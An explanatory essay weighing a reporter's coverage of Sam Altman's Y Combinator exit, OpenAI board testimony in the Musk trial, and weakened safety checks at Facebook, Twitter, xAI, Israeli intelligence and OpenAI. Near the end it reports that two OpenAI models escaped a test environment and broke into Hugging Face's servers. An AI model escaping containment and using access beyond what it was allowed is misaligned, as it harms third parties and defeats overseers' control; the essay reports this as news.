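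In a second denial, issued after the profile appeared, Graham rejected the claim that he and Livingston had removed Altman because partners distrusted him. He said he was correcting "false accounts of my own actions", not defending Altman. He did recall a partner telling him, after Altman resigned, that the partner and others had been unhappy with how Altman ran Y Combinator. Graham replied that Altman had described the partners as content, so Altman was "either out of touch or lying to us", Daring Fireball reported.

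If Graham learned that the partners were unhappy only after Altman had resigned, their unhappiness can't have been his reason for pressing Altman. Graham says the episode taught him to ask partners directly, which suggests that he hadn't known. But Farrow and Marantz wrote that partners had complained to him by 2018. It's hard to see how both versions could be right. A dated message from a partner to Graham would do more to settle the matter than another anonymous interview.

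Only Graham knows his motives directly, but he may not be a neutral witness. Gruber (2026), who writes Daring Fireball, cited one unnamed person as saying that Y Combinator owns about 0.6% of OpenAI, a stake worth over $5 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation. If that figure is right, damage to Altman's reputation could cost Graham a lot of money. But Graham has done little to improve that reputation. His warmest recent remark, during the 2026 trial, was that he didn't think Altman was "less honest than Elon", The Ringer reported.

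Altman has also denied under oath that Y Combinator fired him, according to the New Yorker profile. Graham told the magazine that he and his colleagues had no legal power to fire anyone and could only "apply moral pressure", so Altman's denial could be true even if that pressure left him no real choice.

The published accounts agree that Altman was running two organisations, that Graham's side pressed him to choose, and that he left Y Combinator. Graham also accepts that some partners were unhappy. He and the anonymous sources disagree about whether distrust or self-interest on Altman's part led to the departure, and whether Altman could have kept the job by giving up OpenAI. The Post was probably right that leaving wasn't simply Altman's idea, but nobody has publicly established that he was fired.

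### What the board's witnesses said under oath

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued Altman and the company, accusing them of betraying its nonprofit mission. The case produced much better evidence about the 2023 board than reporters had at the time, because several people involved had to answer questions under oath.

Toner's testimony most closely matches the account of the Post's anonymous source. She testified that there was no single cause but a pattern of behaviour relating to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). The source had also told Dwoskin and Tiku that there was no single catalyst. The article was therefore right about oversight, but it gave too little weight to honesty, which Toner put first. However, the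 anonymous source may have been Toner or someone who got the story from her. If so, her testimony makes a named person accountable for the account but doesn't independently confirm it.

Sutskever was also on the board, but he had worked far more closely with Altman. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he confirmed writing a 52-page memo to the independent directors. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman and had been considering this for at least a year, but had waited until most of the directors were not "obviously friendly with Sam". He kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions with the directors, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

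This supports the idea that Altman was hard to restrain, since Sutskever, the chief scientist, thought he could act only in secret and with a favourable board. Sutskever also had reasons to be lenient towards Altman. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

The memo was weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever described the experiences of several people he had not spoken to, and testified that speaking to them "didn't occur to me". He later said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He believed the directors rushed the process because they were inexperienced.

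The Y Combinator story was one of the claims Sutskever hadn't checked. He wrote in his memo that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out "for similar behaviors", including creating chaos and setting people against each other. He heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap. Sutskever sent the memo before the board acted, so a version of the story was already circulating among OpenAI's leaders when Dwoskin and Tiku reported theirs. They described their three sources as "familiar with the incident", which could mean witnesses or people who had heard about it through a similar chain. Toner repeated the claim in 2024, but she may also have heard it secondhand, so her account adds almost no support.

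Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Sutskever's memo covered a similar dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, but he testified that he didn't know whether that model had gone through the safety board or what Altman had wanted.

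Altman rejected the accusations. Asked about the board's statement that he had not been consistently candid, he told the jury, "I do have doubts that was the full reason", and added that directors had asked him the next morning to return (Daily Journal, *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony*, 2026). He attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. The invitation counts against the directors, since a board certain that its chief executive is a liar wouldn't usually ask him back so soon, but they were also facing the possible collapse of the company. Sutskever later signed the letter calling for Altman's return, saying he wanted to keep OpenAI from being destroyed.

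Altman's testimony also bears on a smaller claim in the Post's article, from the source close to the board, that he wanted a majority of directors who would let him get his way. In court Altman said he had returned on condition that the old board leave and be replaced by one that was "stable" and "would work with me". This is milder wording for what could be the same demand. As Dwoskin and Tiku reported the negotiations, the old board's main success was keeping Altman from having a seat, but he had one by the time of the trial. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he would ever fire himself, Altman said he had "no current plans to do so", according to the Daily Journal.

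The trial did not test everything. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quickly stopped Molo when he tried to bring up the New Yorker profile, Tech Brew reported, and she reminded jurors that lawyers' questions are not evidence. Molo's long list of people who had called Altman a liar therefore matters less than the sworn testimony of Toner, Sutskever and Murati. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and Musk said he would appeal. The claims concerned a charitable trust, so the verdict doesn't show whether Altman misled his board.

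### Influence in Washington

In their article on Altman, Dwoskin and Tiku reported that AI executives and investors considered his negotiations with regulators dangerous to progress in the field, and that critics accused him of trying to stifle smaller open-source competitors. Dwoskin later covered technology leaders' power in government more directly, including in a story about Chris Buskirk, who organises a network of conservative donors.

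The trial also covered Altman's 2023 statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee that he had no equity in OpenAI. In court he confirmed that he holds an indirect interest through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

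## What has she reported about safety teams and other internal checks?

Like directors, safety teams, security chiefs and intelligence analysts can restrain the head of an organisation if someone acts on what they find. Dwoskin has reported on leaders who weakened these checks by cutting staff, making staff justify every measure they proposed, or going ahead despite their warnings. Her evidence that a check was weakened is usually stronger than her evidence of what happened as a result.

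### Facebook's worry about mistakes

Facebook's civic integrity unit, a team of about 200, worked to reduce harm caused by the company's services. In 2019 its members began to hear that Zuckerberg was very worried about "false positives", legitimate speech that Facebook took down by mistake. The company soon asked them to estimate how many false positives each of their projects was producing, according to an anonymous source in the October 2021 article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted.

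Suppose that one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, and that a filter removes 90% of those posts but also wrongly removes 1% of the rest. Out of a million posts, it removes 900 that break the rules and 9,990 that don't. More than nine in ten of its removals are mistakes, even though the filter sounds accurate.

The staff complained that the demand applied only to them. An employee who had quit said the unit "had to justify our existence when other teams didn't". An estimate of false positives shows the downside of a safety measure, but not the harm of going without it.

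Researchers also came to expect objections unrelated to false positives. When they took nine proposals to Zuckerberg in April 2020, including the limit on reshares, they listed how each would affect not only free speech, where false positives are a concern, but also Facebook's public image and MSI.

The evidence about the unit is thin. The accounts of the demand for estimates and of the complaint about it each come from one anonymous person, and the staff seem to have learned of Zuckerberg's worry secondhand. In the printed reply, Facebook's spokesperson did not mention the unit and said in general terms that the company was "constantly making difficult decisions" between free expression and harmful speech.

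### What Twitter's board heard

In August 2022 The Washington Post reported on a complaint that Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, had filed with three federal agencies. Dwoskin helped break the story, according to PBS. Twitter had agreed to implement and monitor security safeguards in a 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, after hackers took over users' accounts in 2009. Zatko alleged that the company had made little progress since the settlement and that executives had misled the board.

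One of his examples was a presentation that an executive prepared for directors in December 2021. It showed that 92% of employees' computers had security software, but omitted that the software had found a third of those machines insecure. Only about 60% of the computers therefore had the software and were secure. The 92% figure could be accurate and still mislead, like the 94% that Zuckerberg gave Congress.

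Zatko said he kept the presentation out of a full board meeting, but that Parag Agrawal, the new chief executive, let it go to a smaller committee a week later. On 4 January Zatko reported internally that this might have been fraudulent. Agrawal fired him two weeks later. Twitter said it had dismissed him for "poor performance and leadership" and that his allegations appeared to be "riddled with inaccuracies". A person familiar with his time there told the Post that the company had investigated his security claims and found them without merit.

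Other insiders supported parts of his account. Three current and former employees agreed that about half the staff had wide and poorly monitored access to internal software, and two said that past reports to privacy regulators were "misleading at best". His claims about spam had less support. Four people described extensive efforts to measure and remove it, although some of the staff doing that work agreed they were understaffed.

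Zatko could receive a financial reward as a whistleblower, and his complaint was useful to Musk, who was then trying to get out of buying Twitter. But Zatko had raised his concerns inside the company months before Musk's bid, so he can't have invented them to help Musk. The timing doesn't show why Agrawal fired him.

### Fewer people at Twitter and xAI

Two months later, The Washington Post's *Documents detail plans to gut Twitter’s workforce* (2022) reported that Musk had told prospective investors he would cut nearly 75% of Twitter's 7,500 workers. The syndicated version carries no byline, so it is safer to credit the Post than Dwoskin.

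Twitter's existing managers had also planned deep cuts. Human resources staff were telling employees that no mass layoffs were planned, but documents showed that managers had intended to cut payroll by about $800 million, which the Post said amounted to nearly a quarter of the workforce. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the article puts the previous year's staff budget at about $1.5 billion. Twitter's top lawyer, Sean Edgett, told employees that the company had put its "cost savings discussions" on hold when it signed the merger agreement and had no confirmation of Musk's plans. Musk did not respond to the Post.

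The article covered Twitter's whole workforce and gave no separate number for safety staff. Its warning about harm to users came mainly from Edwin Chen, who was formerly in charge of Twitter's spam and health metrics. Chen thought Twitter was overstaffed but called cuts on this scale "unimaginable", and predicted that services would fail and nobody left would know how to restore them. He also ran a content-moderation start-up, so he had a commercial interest in the subject. Two weeks later, Ludlow and Wagner (2022) reported in *Elon Musk plans to cut about 3,700 Twitter jobs* that Musk planned to dismiss half the staff, far fewer than he had told investors.

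Two anonymous sources told Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin that xAI, which Musk founded in 2023 to build the Grok chatbot, had a safety team of two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. Their February 2026 article, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, describes how Grok came to produce a wave of sexualised images of real women. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

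The tiny team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so the reporters' evidence about other staff is more relevant to the images. Safety teams at X, formerly Twitter, repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. They also had trouble working out whom to contact at xAI. X's filters mostly caught child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, which doesn't work on newly generated images. Despite the warnings, xAI added its editing tools to X in December.

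xAI had also relaxed its own precautions. It originally advised people on several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but by the summer of 2025 it had changed that rule. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" someone. That is one worker's impression, but the reporters also obtained a waiver in which xAI asked staff to accept exposure to sexual content.

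Neither company answered the Post's detailed questions. Musk had said publicly that Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal" and that he knew of no naked images of minors. X promised to block revealing images of real people "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", but the reporters found that Americans could still make them in the Grok app. Since the promise covered only those jurisdictions, it isn't clear that X broke it. *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) reports that French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February.

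Musk later responded to the departure of xAI's safety staff by saying that such teams are powerless and exist to reassure outsiders, and that at xAI "everyone's job is safety", according to the blogger thezvi's critical summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. There is some truth to this, since a separate team can exist only for show, but if safety really was everyone's job, X's staff should have been able to easily find someone at xAI to warn. After the scandal, xAI began recruiting for its safety team.

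### Doubts inside Israeli intelligence

*Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024) investigates an army instead of a company. Dwoskin apparently wrote it without a co-author, so it is unusually good evidence that weakened checks interest her and not only her colleagues.

Unit 8200, the signals intelligence division of the Israel Defence Forces (IDF), used a program called Lavender to score how likely a Palestinian was to belong to a militant group. A larger system, the Gospel, drew on many such programs to recommend targets. Human review was the IDF's main safeguard, and the IDF still requires an officer to approve each recommendation.

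Two people told Dwoskin that at the start of the war the IDF cut the human-derived intelligence needed to support a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any corroboration. Another person familiar with the work thought the cut from two pieces to one was acceptable in wartime, and objected only that people "sometimes cut all the work". An officer could still approve every target, as the rule requires, with much less intelligence to go on.

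An internal audit found that some of the software for processing Arabic misinterpreted important slang. For example, Hamas operatives used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software didn't distinguish the two meanings. Reports to senior commanders didn't show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm, so a commander who distrusted the software had no way to discount its results.

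The IDF called claims that its use of AI endangers lives "off the mark" and said the tools had reduced harm to civilians and made the human-led process more accurate. It gave no error rate, and its critics didn't have one. The audit covered language tools, so it doesn't show how often Lavender picked out the wrong person. Dwoskin's sources tell us much more about the relaxed rules than about how many mistakes followed.

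Three people said that before the war the unit cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. Yossi Sariel, who took command in 2021, and other intelligence leaders oversaw these changes. Two former senior military leaders told The Washington Post that the emphasis on technology had eroded a "culture of warning" in which junior analysts could take their concerns straight to top commanders. They considered this a significant reason why Hamas surprised Israel on 7 October 2023. An analyst had found Hamas's plans for breaking into Israel but couldn't get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time.

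That failure is serious whatever caused it, but it is less certain that AI did. Senior officers can ignore a junior analyst in a unit with no algorithms, and the former leaders who now blame the reorganisation may have opposed it.

### One week to test GPT-4o

Dwoskin's colleagues did the Post's reporting on OpenAI's safety tests. In 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would rigorously test new models. In the spring of 2024, it squeezed tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date, according to a July 2024 Post article that the Sun Journal reprinted. One of three anonymous sources said OpenAI had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

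OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners", though it admitted the launch was stressful. A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said a week was enough but "not the best way to do it". Company leaders had also agreed to release an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. That makes the party sound less reckless, because bad results could still have changed what OpenAI launched. Fortune (2024) later reported that staff had nine days. The employees who complained had expected the model to pass, but they objected to how OpenAI treated the process.

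Pranshu Verma, Zakrzewski and Tiku wrote another article that month, about whether OpenAI's staff could take their concerns outside the company. Anonymous whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had illegally prohibited employees from warning regulators about the risks of its technology (eDiscovery Today, 2024). According to their letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which The Washington Post obtained, staff had to give up their right to whistleblower payments. Senator Chuck Grassley's office also gave the Associated Press a copy, so the letter's contents are well established, but its claim that OpenAI's agreements with staff broke the law is still only an allegation.

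### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has since reorganised its safety staff several times. It had created the Superalignment team in 2023 to prevent existential risks from far more advanced AI, and promised this work 20% of its computing power. The company never provided that computing power, according to sources in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's work to other parts of the company. By August, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left, Fortune reported.

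In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was also leaving. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). That same month, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company.

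The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," the company told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle biological risks, cybersecurity and other areas separately. OpenAI says that its research leaders in these areas all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin argued that no single team now sees all the risks together. Jain presumably does, but one executive overseeing several specialists is not the same as having one team assess a model as a whole.

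In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and denied punishing them for speaking out. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

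OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the dismissed employees are accused of mishandling, so outsiders can't judge who is right. The dismissals could discourage other staff even if justified. Employees who work with outside evaluators need to know what they can share, and they can't learn that from a vague accusation.

### Does a smaller safety team mean less safety?

Breaking up a safety team doesn't necessarily make a company's AI less safe. When OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team, it moved the work elsewhere, and people who sit with the engineers building a model may find a problem sooner than a separate department would. Software can also take over some of the work. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a tool called Control Room, launched in November 2026, as "a new way to track and stop AI workloads". Team size is also a poor measure of harm. Facebook had tens of thousands of safety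 staff and still, by its own estimates, removed very little hate speech.

But cutting a team can also make harm harder to see. Zatko said he could not get a direct answer about how much spam there was across all of Twitter, and cited a source who said the company was afraid to find out. If the people who would measure a problem leave, a lack of bad news is not very reassuring. Two or three people, as at xAI, cannot test a chatbot for every major danger, however good they are.

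A safety team's independence matters as well as its size. A safety researcher whose manager is responsible for a launch date may have less chance of delaying the launch than one on a separate team, even if both find the same flaw. In 2024, the preparedness team had the full support of top executives, according to its representative, but still had to fit its tests around a launch date those executives had set.

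According to the Financial Times, OpenAI still had a separate preparedness team when its models escaped in the Hugging Face incident, so the team's presence didn't prevent the incident and its later disbanding can't have caused it. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the models may have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development temporarily. If they are right, whether any of OpenAI's safety staff could have ordered that pause matters more than how many there were.
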